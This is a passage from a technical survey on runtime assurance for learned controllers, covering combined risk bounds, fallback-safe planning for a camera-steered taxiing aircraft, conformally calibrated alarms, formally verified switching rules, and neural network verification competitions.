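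Monitors that check only whether learned agents' messages agree have no trusted channel, so by the same argument they cannot withstand even one false channel. In a simulation, five agents each correctly reported what their falsified data implied, and no trust score fell below 0.48 while the network became overloaded. By contrast, the score of a single agent that was plainly wrong fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

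The numbers come from small simulated networks and depend on the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from data with an error of about 0.14%, the calculated number of tolerable false channels rose from one to three, although the network had not changed. Designers should therefore require a minimum margin *γ* instead of accepting any value above zero. The attacker also needs an accurate model. When the attacker's model had a 1% error, the attack became detectable in 92% of random trials.

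An attacker can also overload a cell with real traffic from many phones, without falsifying anything. In a separate simulation, the system stayed safe with 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5. The monitor measured the load correctly and switched to the fallback in time, but the fallback lacked the capacity to bring the load back down.

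## How the risks add up to one guarantee

A gated machine can fail because the gate uses a wrong estimate of the machine's state, because the gate lets through a command it should block, or because the fallback does not work as proved. Wan and colleagues bound each of these risks separately and add the bounds to get a single bound for a whole run.

### The combined bound

As described earlier, their gate keeps a set *C*ₜ of possible states and computes a set *Â*ₜ of admitted commands, all of which should be viable in every state in *C*ₜ. The bound uses three limits:

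- The estimation risk *Γ* limits the probability that the true state is ever outside *C*ₜ during the run.
- The admission risk *ε*ₜ limits the probability that, at step *t*, *Â*ₜ contains a command that is not viable in every state in *C*ₜ.
- The certificate risk *η* limits the probability that the plant or the fallback behaves in a way that the designer's proof ruled out.

For a run of *T* steps,

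P(any safety violation) ≤ *Γ* + Σ *ε*ₜ + *η*, summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that none of these failures happens. At every step the true state is in *C*ₜ, and every admitted command is viable in all of *C*ₜ. Every admitted command is therefore viable in the true state.
2. A viable command leaves the machine in a state from which the fallback works. Whenever the gate calls the fallback, it therefore does so from a state that the designer's proof covers, and no violation follows.
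3. A violation therefore requires at least one of the failures. By the union bound, its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities.

Each limit rests on an assumption of its own:

| Risk | What the designer has to assume or prove |
|---|---|
| Estimation, *Γ* | The noise model is right, and the set of possible states holds for the whole run at once |
| Admission, *ε*ₜ | The gate's program computes the admitted commands correctly |
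| Certificate, *η* | The plant, its actuators and its disturbances stay within the model used to verify the fallback |

The no-bypass condition has no term in the sum because Wan and colleagues assume it always holds. A designer who can't rule out a bypass could add the probability of one during the run as a fourth term, again by the union bound.

All the limits must hold whatever the learned controller does. If they do, engineers can replace the network, even during a run, and the bound stays the same. A worse network would only make the fallback take over more often.

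### A budget for one hour

Suppose the cart runs for an hour, or 36,000 control periods. Its state estimate fails at some point in at most 0.2% of such runs, so *Γ* = 0.002. The proof about its brakes leaves a risk of *η* = 0.001. If the gate's computation adds no risk, the total risk is at most 0.002 + 0 + 0.001 = 0.003, or three runs in a thousand.

Now suppose that the gate tests commands by simulating a random sample of possible futures, and that this test gives a wrong result with a probability of one in a million per step. Over 36,000 steps, the admission risk adds up to 0.036, which raises the total to 0.039, thirteen times the earlier figure. To keep the admission risk to 0.001, the designer would need an error rate of about 1 in 36 million per step.

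Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic admission computation. The cart's gate already uses one to calculate the highest acceleration that is safe in the worst case. If the designer proves once that this calculation is correct, *ε*ₜ is zero at every step, and the bound shrinks to *Γ* + *η*.

If the designer has only a separate limit *γ*ₜ on the estimation risk at each step, instead of one limit *Γ* for the whole run, the bound becomes Σ (*γ*ₜ + *ε*ₜ) + *η*. Keeping the estimation risk's share of the bound at 0.002 would then require an error rate of about 1 in 18 million per step.

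Reducing *Γ* further usually means allowing for a larger set of possible states, so the gate admits fewer commands. Better sensors can shrink that set at the same *Γ*, which lets the learned controller do more without changing the limit on the risk.

No monitor can bring the total below *η*. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 30 failed test episodes, and in all of them the fallback had taken over but could not recover the situation. It concludes that the remaining failures came mainly from weak recovery, not from poor detection.

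Classical Simplex is the special case where the gate has the exact state, checks one command per period and switches by a deterministic rule. *C*ₜ then contains only the true state, so *Γ* and every *ε*ₜ are zero and the bound is *η*. A barrier function filter with an exact state and a correct model also has no estimation or admission risk.

### A taxiing aircraft that steers by camera

Wan and colleagues do not cover how to verify a fallback or obtain *η* for a particular machine. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents an early example of a complete system. MPC is model predictive control, the planning method described earlier. The system's learned component is a network that reads camera images, while a conventional planner chooses the commands.

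In the main simulation, an aircraft taxis along a runway at about 5 metres per second and must stay within 6 metres of the centre line. The camera network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Other sensors measure its speed, and the proof assumes they are always right. When the camera network fails, the aircraft no longer has a reliable estimate of its position on the runway, and its fallback is to brake to a stop.

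Sinha and colleagues use the term "recovery set" for the states in which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely without the failed sensor. For the aircraft, these are all states in which it stands still on the runway, because it can stay there without a camera by keeping its brakes on. The much larger recoverable set also includes every state from which the aircraft can still reach such a stop.

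The designer also has to decide how much error to allow from the camera network in normal operation. Sinha and colleagues allow errors of up to 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading, and call anything larger a perception fault. Wider limits would make the planner more cautious all the time, while narrower ones would trigger the fallback more often.

### Keeping a braking plan ready

Braking is unsafe from some states on the runway. Suppose that full braking slows the aircraft by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. The camera network estimates that the aircraft is 3 metres from the centre line and heading 5 degrees away from it. Within the error limits, the aircraft could be 4.3 metres out and heading 12 degrees away. If it braked in a straight line, it would move another 2.6 metres sideways and leave the runway.

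The planner therefore keeps a workable fallback plan ready at all times. One control period runs as follows:

1. The network produces a new position and heading, and the monitor checks whether to raise an alarm.
2. If there is no alarm, the planner looks for two plans. The normal plan follows the centre line, and the fallback plan brings the aircraft to a stop on the runway.
3. The fallback plan must work for every position and heading within the error limits and for every disturbance in the model. Both plans must begin with the same command.
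4. The aircraft carries out this command and stores the rest of the fallback plan.
5. If there is an alarm, the aircraft ignores the new camera estimate and follows the stored fallback plan until it stops.

The shared first command matters because, if a fault appears one period later, the aircraft has already carried out the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the second. It needs no new position estimate, because the plan started from the last good estimate.

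Sinha and colleagues prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway if a valid plan exists at the start and the camera error stays within its limits until the alarm. The proof uses the same argument as ordinary model predictive control, with braking as the command added to the old plan.

An aircraft 5.5 metres from the centre line is safe, but the camera network may estimate the distance as 6.8 metres, which would put the aircraft off the runway. The planner may then find no valid plan. To keep the guarantee, the controller also starts the fallback whenever this happens.

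The fallback plan has to exist before the fault, as a drone simulation showed. The drone had to cross a road, and if its camera failed, its only safe option was to land on one side or the other. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing place on the near side within reach and slowed the drone down until it found a safe plan for landing on the far side. With a simpler controller that looked for a landing plan only after the camera had failed, the drone came down on the road. These drone simulations used a perfect alarm, so they tested only the planning.

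### An alarm calibrated on first faults

The aircraft has no perfect alarm. Its monitor uses an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress clear-weather images and reconstruct them. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold as follows:

1. Record complete runs in which the aircraft's true position is known.
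2. In each run, find the first step at which the camera error exceeds its limits, and keep the anomaly score from that step.
3. Leave out the runs without a fault. Call the number of remaining scores *m*.
4. Set the threshold so that only about a share *δ* of these scores lie below it.

Suppose there are 39 recorded faults and the alarm sounds when the score exceeds the second-lowest score among them. If the first fault in a new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 positions in the combined ranking. The alarm misses the fault only if its score is one of the lowest two, so the chance of a missed alarm is 2/40, or 5%.

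Sinha and colleagues adapted this method from *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). The general bound on the chance of a missed alarm is *δ* + 1/(*m* + 1). The 1/(*m* + 1) term covers rounding, since a share *δ* of the scores is rarely a whole number. The bound holds for any anomaly score, but a poor one causes more false alarms.

For the whole run, the result is

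P(the aircraft stays on the runway) ≥ 1 − *δ* − 1/(*m* + 1) − TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of first faults in the calibration data and in operation. In the combined bound, all of the stated risk counts as estimation risk. The admission and certificate risks are zero only under the assumptions that the planner checks every possible future and that the speed measurement and disturbance limits always hold.

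### Why the first fault is enough

The first-fault method does not have to add up the monitor's errors over a long series of similar images.

Before the first fault, the camera error is within the limits the planner allows for, so the aircraft is safe without an alarm. If the alarm sounds at or before the first fault, the aircraft follows a valid fallback plan and stops, so the monitor's later behavior doesn't matter. The guarantee can therefore fail only if the monitor raises no alarm at the step where the first fault occurs.

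Each run has at most one first fault, so it supplies at most one calibration case. Dependence between steps therefore doesn't invalidate the guarantee, as with the whole-run calibration described earlier. The limit on missed alarms is the same for a run of a hundred steps as for a run of a million, provided the calibration runs are equally long.

The method counts an alarm one step after the first fault as missed, even if the aircraft could still have stopped safely. It does not limit false alarms, which become more likely in longer runs because the score can cross the threshold at every step.

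### Collecting matching data

Sinha and colleagues point out that nobody can bound the total variation term tightly without further assumptions. They remove this term by collecting the calibration data with the same planner and mix of weather as in operation. The simulator tracks the aircraft's true position, so during data collection it triggers the fallback exactly at the first fault. This also keeps the aircraft on the runway while they collect examples of faults.

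The argument compares two runs with identical weather and disturbances, one using the simulator's perfect alarm and the other the calibrated alarm. The aircraft behaves the same in both until one of the alarms sounds. If the calibrated alarm misses the first fault, it was silent up to that point, so the anomaly score at the fault is the one that data collection would have recorded. Calibration limits the probability that this score is below the threshold, as it must be for the alarm to miss the fault.

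The published proof differs slightly, and one of its steps does not hold in general. That step is limited to runs without an earlier alarm and assumes that their first faults are distributed like those in the calibration data. But excluding runs with earlier alarms removes those in which the score rises early, so the remaining faults tend to have lower scores. The overall bound still holds because a run with an early alarm cannot also have a missed alarm.

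On a real runway, the designer would need an accurate second measurement of the aircraft's position while collecting the data. A different planner or a new mix of weather would bring the total variation term back.

### Results on the simulated runway

The camera network learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In operation, visibility got worse partway through about a third of the runs. The causes included darkness, rain, snow and motion blur, and their effects ranged from barely noticeable to almost complete loss of visibility. In a separate demonstration without the fallback, rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

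Sinha and colleagues calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The share of missed faults stayed below the theoretical limit at every setting they tried. False alarms, meaning interventions in runs without a perception fault, were close to zero even when the total allowed risk was only 5%. The aircraft never left the runway when the total allowed risk was 10%.

Sinha and colleagues also worked out what would have happened without the fallback. In more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback took over, the aircraft would otherwise have left the runway. In the rest, it would have stayed on the runway, so stopping was unnecessary. They attribute these unnecessary stops to the imperfect anomaly score.

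These are strong results for so little calibration data, but they come from a simulator. The aircraft's equations are nonlinear, and for such systems Sinha and colleagues replace the full set of possible futures with a finite sample. The planner might therefore overlook a disturbance that would push the aircraft off the runway, a risk that the stated 10% does not include.

### How many faults a target needs

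The minimum for split conformal prediction, 1/*α* − 1 cases for a target of *α*, applies here to recorded faults. With fewer, the method can reach the target only by sounding the alarm all the time. (The rounding term in the published bound raises the minimum by one.)

The table gives this minimum for several targets and shows how many runs a designer would need on average to record that many faults.

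| Missed faults allowed | Recorded faults needed | Runs needed if one in three has a fault | Runs needed if one in 1,000 has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 19,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 99,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 3,000 | about 1 million |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | about 30,000 | about 10 million |

Sinha and colleagues do not report how many of their 100 runs had a fault. If faults occurred in every run with bad weather and in no others, about 33 runs had one, which is too few for any target below about 3%.

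The 5% is again an average over calibration sets. With the minimum of 19 recorded faults, about one set in seven gives an alarm that misses more than 10% of new faults. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 recorded faults for a 5% target, to avoid too many false alarms. They also prove that if an alarm depends only on how the new score ranks among the recorded ones, and meets this target with only nine faults, it must give a false alarm in at least half of all safe cases.

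These targets apply to runs that have a fault. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the miss rate by the share of runs that have a fault. If the alarm misses 10% of faults and a third of runs have one, about 3.3% of all runs have a missed fault. Sinha and colleagues' bound leaves out the share of runs that have a fault, so it is more cautious than necessary.

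The factor makes rare faults less of an obstacle than they appear in the table. Suppose at most 0.01% of all runs may have a missed fault. If one run in 1,000 has a fault, the alarm can miss up to 10% of faults, and guaranteeing that limit takes nine recorded faults, or about 9,000 runs. If a third of all runs have a fault, the alarm can miss only 0.03% of faults, and the guarantee takes 3,333 recorded faults, or about 10,000 runs. The number of runs is nearly the same, but the designer also has to know how common faults are.

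Failures can cluster even when the average risk is low. Luo and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies to each new case separately, and that failures in different cases may be related. This hardly matters to a driver who meets one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but it matters more to a company with a large fleet, because the same unusual weather could make the alarms fail in many vehicles at once. In two sets of real driving data, Luo and colleagues found little correlation between failures.

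### What later systems relax

Fallback-Safe MPC needs a numerical limit on the camera error, but some dangers are hard to describe in numbers. Feldman and colleagues instead let a person watch the robot and stop it when its behaviour looks unsafe. An alarm sounds when the robot comes close enough to a state in which the person stopped it. In a simulation with a quadcopter whose planner did not know about four obstacles, 52% of the demonstration flights crashed. With 25 recorded crashes and a 20% limit on missed alarms, on average at most 10.4% of flights (20% of 52%) should crash without a warning. None of the 50 test flights with the alarm crashed.

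In this simulation the recorded flights ended at the collision, so the theorem limits only the share of crashes in which no alarm had sounded by then. The alarms in the test flights came in time, but the theorem does not guarantee this. To get a guarantee about earlier warnings, the person has to stop the robot sooner or afterwards mark an earlier moment as unsafe. Even then, the theorem does not show that a backup controller can recover the robot.

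Other designers avoid recording faults. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates its alarm using only normal data. This limits how often the alarm mistakes a normal situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one, so the calibration gives no value for *Γ*.

The requirement that the mix of environments stay fixed is harder to remove. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses it for robots that plan around moving obstacles, using a robust form of conformal prediction to allow for the obstacles behaving differently in operation than in the calibration data.

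Fallback-Safe MPC also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm ends the run just as a real fault does. If the aircraft set off again after the rain, its next fault would be the second of the run, and the calibration covers only first faults.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which also uses a taxiing aircraft, avoids a permanent handover. For each camera image, it computes a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and it allows only actions permitted in all of those states. This is close to Wan and colleagues' admission rule. But the guarantee holds for each image separately, so the risk adds up over a run. The proof for whole runs assumes perfect perception. The pouring robot of Kim and colleagues has a similar limitation, because its calibration bounds the risk for each short sequence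 of movements.

*AutoAgent0* (2026), a control system for self-driving cars, returns to normal driving when a recovery manoeuvre ends and a normal plan passes its checks again. If no plan passes, the car brakes, but braking does not have the same assurance as a checked plan. A designer using the combined bound would have to prove separately when braking is safe and include the remaining risk in *η*.

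Stopping may also be unnecessary if the system can correct the faulty estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tests this in 54 simulated driving scenarios. The car completed all of them safely when it had exact information about its surroundings, but only 9 when it relied on its learned perception alone. With the correction method, it safely completed 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the perception errors did not fit the model that the designers had built from data, so the safety theorem did not apply.

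Some systems choose or create the fallback during operation. The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes AESOP, which uses large language models to select a fallback strategy, and FORTRESS, which generates new ones. FORTRESS counts a new fallback as safe if it stays away from known failure states. That test cannot rule out failures nobody has recorded, so it does not provide a value for *η*.

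## What has been verified so far

When engineers call a gated system verified, they have usually proved something about one part of it, such as the switching rule, the fallback or the alarm, and tested the rest. The proofs are also about mathematical models, and the program that runs on the machine may behave differently from its model.

Two groups have proved that the switching architecture itself is safe under stated assumptions. Slagel, White and colleagues did this for drones at NASA's Langley Research Center (*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*), and Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues did it for a car that has to pull over (*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, 2023). Musau, Hamilton and colleagues built a gate for small race cars that computes where the car could go in the next second (*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time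 Reachability*, 2022). Feldman, Harp and colleagues calibrated an alarm for test pilots (*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, 2025). The table compares these results with the pendulum of Nesti and colleagues and three systems from earlier sections.

| System | What the proof or calculation covers | Main assumptions | What tests have to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, Slagel and colleagues | The whole switching system, for any learned controller | Top speeds hold, the monitor checks on time, the drone obeys its equations | Everything outside the model |
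| Car pulling over, Eberhart and colleagues | Two layers of fallback and the switching between them | Limits on how other cars brake and follow | Behaviour in simulated traffic |
| Race car, Musau and colleagues | All positions the modelled car can reach in one second | The command stays fixed and other cars keep their course | The fallback |
| Pendulum, Nesti and colleagues | A region of recoverable states, computed from the equations | The network cannot push the state far outside it between checks | The region's boundary and the hardware |
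| Test-flight alarm, Feldman and colleagues | The share of unsafe manoeuvres without a timely alarm | The real aircraft resembles the simulated ones | The pilot's recovery |
| Delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues | The steering fallback | No wheel slip or actuator delay | The margin used on the real robot |
| Simulated F-16s, Mehmood and colleagues | Every plan the gate accepts | Aircraft fly exactly as predicted | Flight with disturbances |
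| Taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues | The chance of leaving the runway | Same planner and weather mix as in calibration | Whether sampled futures are enough |

### A switching rule checked by computer

Slagel and colleagues describe Simplex as a loop. If the state is in a set *M*, the learned controller acts for at most *τ* seconds before the monitor checks again. If the state is outside *M*, the fallback acts. Their theorem states that the system always stays in the safe set *S* if the designer can find a set *G* that meets three conditions:

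1. The system starts in *S*, and also in *M* or *G*.
2. Whenever the learned controller takes over in a state that is in both *S* and *M*, the system is still in *S* when it stops, and also in *M* or *G*.
3. From every state in *G*, the fallback keeps the system in *S* for as long as it runs.

*G* describes states in which the fallback works, so those states are part of the recoverable set. While the learned controller is in control, the second condition keeps the system safe and ensures that the fallback will work if the state leaves *M*. The third condition keeps the system safe after the fallback takes over.

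Slagel and colleagues proved this theorem in PVS, a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a person's proof steps only if they follow from its rules. They added an extension called Plaidypvs, which can represent machines that move continuously while software makes decisions at separate moments. It also lets users reason about a component without describing how it works, which is necessary if the component is a neural network.

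A designer who knows nothing about the network can establish the second condition only with a limit on how far the network can move the machine between two checks. All three drone examples use an assumed top speed for this reason.

In one example, two drones fly towards each other along the same line, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. Suppose they must stay 10 metres apart, each flies at up to 10 metres per second, the fallback accelerates sideways at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. Moving 10 metres sideways takes 2 seconds, during which the drones approach each other by up to 40 metres. They can approach by another 2 metres between checks. Adding the 10-metre separation, the fallback has to take over when the drones are 52 metres apart. The proof assumes that the other drone flies straight on, so the theorem no longer applies if that drone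 dodges to the same side.

In another example, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The learned controller may fly in the inner part. In the ring around it, the fallback turns the aircraft until it faces the centre and then flies straight there. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus the diameter of the widest turn. For an aircraft with a speed of up to 28 metres per second, a turn rate of 0.2 radians per second and a check every half second, the ring must be at least 294 metres wide.

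Designers can use such calculations to determine how often a monitor has to check and how much room the fallback needs. For the two approaching drones, Slagel and colleagues also proved that the learned controller can regain control. This result is weaker than the safety theorem because it shows only that at least one possible run leads back to *M*.

### From the model to the running code

To apply such a proof to a real drone, the drone's designers would also have to show that the compiled software computes the switching condition correctly and on time, that the sensors are accurate enough, and that the drone moves as the equations predict. Slagel and colleagues leave deployment problems to other work.

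Even when a program and its safety proof are both correct, the proof can stop applying if the timing changes. The cart's gate in an earlier section checked every 0.1 seconds and handed over 11.4 metres from the wall. If the computer sometimes skips a check, the learned controller may accelerate for 0.2 seconds, and the gate would need to hand over at 12.9 metres. The theorem assumes the original *τ*, so it no longer applies to the cart.

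The equations can also leave out a physical effect, such as wind in the airspace example. At the turn rate given above, half a turn takes about 16 seconds, and a steady wind of 10 metres per second would carry the aircraft about 157 metres off the path in the proof.

A proof assistant also checks only the statement that people enter into it, which may differ from the one in print. The paper's third example is a drone that follows another. Suppose the leader hovers, the follower flies at up to 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the two must stay more than 2 metres apart. The formula printed in the paper lets the learned controller keep control at any distance above 11.975 metres, but the correct threshold is 13 metres. At 12 metres and full speed, the follower can be 11 metres away at the next check. It then needs 10 metres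 to stop and ends up 1 metre from the leader.

Another printed condition in the same example compares a position with a time, so these may be misprints absent from the PVS files. But an engineer who copied the formula from the paper would build an unsafe gate and believe it was verified.

Some general-purpose software verifiers, such as CBMC and ESBMC, analyse programs directly, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists them among the tools used on neural networks. It also points out that research on formalising neural networks has developed in isolation from the mainstream tools for verifying them. A designer who wants one argument from the physics down to the code therefore has to connect proofs from separate tools and justify each connection.

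### Layered fallbacks for a car pulling over

Eberhart and colleagues start from responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that tell a car how much distance to keep and how to respond when the distance gets too short. Suppose the car drives at speed *v* behind another at speed *v*′. The required distance is

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*′²/(2*b*′),

or zero if this is negative. Here *ρ* is the response time, *a* the car's highest acceleration, *b* its braking rate and *b*′ the hardest braking expected from the car ahead. The first three terms are the cart's handover distance from the section on gates. The last is the distance that the car ahead still covers while it stops.

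When both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *b*′ = 8 metres per second squared, the rule requires a gap of about 40 metres. If the car ahead hits an obstacle and stops almost at once, the car behind needs about 65 metres. The proof does not cover that case because the car ahead slows down faster than the rule assumes.

Eberhart and colleagues use two fallbacks. The first brings the car to a chosen stopping place on the shoulder without a collision, but its proof assumes that all other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them brakes or accelerates, the second fallback takes over. It only keeps a safe distance from the cars ahead and no longer steers toward the shoulder. When the situation allows, the system returns control to the first fallback and then to the main controller.

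The proof therefore gives two guarantees. If the other cars keep their speed, the car avoids collisions and stops at the chosen place. If they change speed, it still avoids hitting cars ahead, provided cars behind keep a safe distance. A single fallback could offer only one of these guarantees. This is a practical way to handle uncertain assumptions because not all safety depends on the strongest one.

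Neither guarantee for the layered system ensures that the manoeuvre ends, since the car could in principle switch back and forth forever. For a single pair of controllers, Eberhart and colleagues show how to rule this out, for instance by allowing only a fixed number of switches.

They tested the design in simulation with a prototype planner from Mazda as the main controller. This planner generates many short paths and picks the best one by a fixed formula, so it is not a learned controller, but the proof would apply to a learned one in the same way. None of the simulations ended in a collision. In one of them, a car in the neighbouring lane braked for half a second while the test car was accelerating to merge. The second fallback braked the test car, and once the other car stopped braking, the first fallback took over again and completed the merge. When the other car braked for two seconds,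 the test car merged further back.

Eberhart and colleagues' claim that "controllers backed by logical proofs never go wrong" is true of the modelled car in the modelled traffic. On a real road, the proof may be most useful for its explicit list of what other drivers must do for it to hold.

### Reachability on a small race car

Musau and colleagues worked with race cars one tenth the size of real ones. Their gate does most of its work while the car drives. Twenty times a second, it does the following:

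1. It takes the main controller's steering and speed command and assumes that it stays the same for the next second.
2. It covers all positions the car could reach in that time with boxes, allowing for stated errors in the model.
3. It does the same for the other cars, which it assumes will keep their speed and direction.
4. If the boxes touch a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes, it repeats the calculation with smaller time steps, because coarse boxes can overlap when the cars would not.
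5. If the boxes still touch when the time runs out, the fallback takes over.

The boxes cover every position that the model allows, so within the model this check, repeated for every command, proves that the command causes no collision within a second. It does not prove that the fallback could still keep the car safe afterwards, which a viable action requires.

The fallback steers towards the widest gap, drives at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and stops when an obstacle is less than half a metre away. Musau and colleagues chose not to verify it because their aim was to test the gate. They state that proving the system free of collisions would require verifying both the fallback and the gate.

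They tried three main controllers in simulation. One followed a fixed path, one was a neural network that steered by camera, and one steered towards the widest gap, like the fallback but faster. The table adds up their results for twelve combinations of speed, obstacles and opponents, with five one-minute runs each.

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no gate | Runs with a collision, with gate |
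|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The gate helped the two weaker controllers a great deal but made the best one, the gap follower, worse. With the gate on, the gap follower had ten collisions, all at its lowest speed, 0.5 metres per second, against two opponents. It had none in those settings with the gate off. The gate rated only about 17% of its commands there as safe, so the fallback, a slower version of the same controller, drove most of the time. The opponents drove at 0.5 metres per second, so the fallback may have become an obstacle for them, though the figures do not show whether this caused the collisions.

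In later experiments, looking more than one second ahead eliminated all collisions, but the fallback drove much more of the time. These results are good evidence for the longer horizon in those settings, though they do not prove that the fallback is safe.

The gate usually ran fast enough on the car's own small computer, where it had 25 milliseconds for each decision and used about 10 on average. At 1 metre per second it missed 0.03% of its deadlines, or about 22 an hour. On a laptop that also ran the simulation, it missed 2.8%, or about 34 a minute. The software ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program gets processor time, so Musau and colleagues could report only the longest times they observed. A proof that assumes a check in every period would need an upper limit that always holds.

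They also measured how allowing for errors in the model affects how often the learned controller drives. The camera network drove about 80% of the time with no allowance, 56% when the gate allowed for errors of 25% in the car's parameters, and 38% when it allowed for errors of 45%. When the car also had to estimate its own position instead of receiving it from the simulator, the network drove only 1.6% of the time at the 45% setting. A designer who knows little about the machine can still build a cautious gate, but the learned controller will then almost never drive.

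### A pendulum with strict timing

Nesti and colleagues handle timing more strictly. The monitor for their pendulum runs every 2 milliseconds on a real-time operating system, which gives urgent tasks priority. The network has to deliver a command every 4 milliseconds, and the longest of 10,000 measured times was 3.976 milliseconds, which leaves almost no margin. But the monitor also checks whether the network's latest command is fresh, and if it is outdated, the fallback takes over.

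The proof about the pendulum is less complete. Nesti and colleagues used an optimization to find an ellipsoid of states from which the fallback should bring the pole back upright. They then simulated the fallback from many points on the ellipsoid's boundary, varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%, and it recovered every time. They point out that sampling cannot rule out a failure between the points they tested.

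Their gate also checks only the current state. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next state, since a single bad command could push the pendulum out of the recoverable region. They omitted this prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was conservative, and they never saw the problem in their experiments. Shrinking the ellipsoid in advance, as described earlier for recoverable sets, could have closed this gap without extra computation during operation. Checking whether a state lies inside the ellipsoid took less than half a microsecond.

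### An alarm for test pilots

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only roughly. Feldman and colleagues want to warn the pilot before such a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. In their example, the pilot commands the rudder in one direction for a second and then in the other. They count the manoeuvre as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration due to gravity.

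They simulated the manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft parameters until they had 50 unsafe runs. A simple model uses the last three sensor readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. The alarm sounds if the predicted state is close enough to states from unsafe runs, compared with states from safe ones. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the alarm misses at most a chosen share *ε* of unsafe runs, where a miss means that the alarm did not sound at least a quarter of a second in advance.

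In simulated tests with ten separately calibrated alarms and 500 manoeuvres, the average share of missed warnings stayed below the limit. With 50 unsafe runs, the smallest limit the method can guarantee without sounding the alarm constantly is 1/51, or about 2%.

The guarantee holds only until the alarm sounds. The fallback in this system is the pilot, who has to notice the warning and abort the manoeuvre. The theorem does not show that a quarter of a second is enough time to do so, or that aborting at that moment keeps the acceleration within its limit.

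The 2% is also an average over aircraft. In the simulations, the aircraft's parameters determine what happens during the manoeuvre, so if the alarm misses the danger in a particular aircraft, it will miss it every time the pilot repeats the manoeuvre. Repeated test flights of one aircraft are therefore not independent draws. Feldman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and have not yet tried the alarm in flight.

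### Proving the neural network safe

If a designer could prove that the learned controller itself keeps the machine safe, the machine would not need a gate. The tools used for such a proof could also verify a learned fallback. Two annual competitions measure progress on different versions of this verification problem.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports the latest results of a competition for tools that verify networks on their own. Each tool receives a trained network and a requirement on its outputs for a range of inputs. For the cart, a tool might have to prove that the network always commands braking when the wall is less than 15 metres away. As with the aircraft collision-avoidance networks described earlier, such a proof does not show that the whole machine is safe.

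The ARCH competition has a category for complete control loops. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, cover the 2025 round and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the one after it. A typical tool works in steps:

1. It starts with a set of possible states.
2. It computes limits on the commands that the network could give anywhere in that set.
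3. It computes a set that contains every state those commands could lead to.
4. It repeats this for every control period and checks that the sets stay out of danger and end at the goal.

Each step has to overestimate the true set a little, and the overestimates compound. If every step makes the set 5% too wide, it is more than 11 times its true width after 50 steps and about 130 times after 100. The tool may then flag a possible danger that the system would never reach. This result is inconclusive, since the tool has neither proved safety nor found a failure.

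In a 2025 competition, five tools attempted 12 problems from nine control systems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses the same problems to compare a new tool, CLIPPER, with others from the competition. CLIPPER solved two of the largest problems, an aircraft with 12 state variables and an attitude controller with 6. An established tool, CORA, gave inconclusive results on both, and a third, immrax, solved them but took four to six times as long as CLIPPER. CORA was faster on some of the other problems. A few of the requirements in the problem set are false, so no sound tool can prove them.

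Twelve state variables is well beyond the limit of about five for grid-based reachability, but the two results are not directly comparable. The grid method finds every state from which some controller can keep the system safe, while these tools check one network from one set of starting states over a limited time. A gate would need the grid method's broader result, because it has to determine whether the fallback works from whatever state the learned controller has reached.

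*Closing the Loop* also analyses the systems in discrete time, and notes that results for continuous motion do not automatically carry over. A safety proof in discrete time may not cover continuous motion either, because a system proved safe at every check could still hit a thin obstacle between checks.

According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the current challenges are the size of the problems and the limited range of properties that people can express. For example, a designer can write "the distance to the wall stays positive" as a formula, but the requirement for a network that steers by camera would have to describe every image that contains a pedestrian, and nobody has such a description. The gate in the systems described above avoids this problem by using measured positions and speeds.

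### Ground collision avoidance in service

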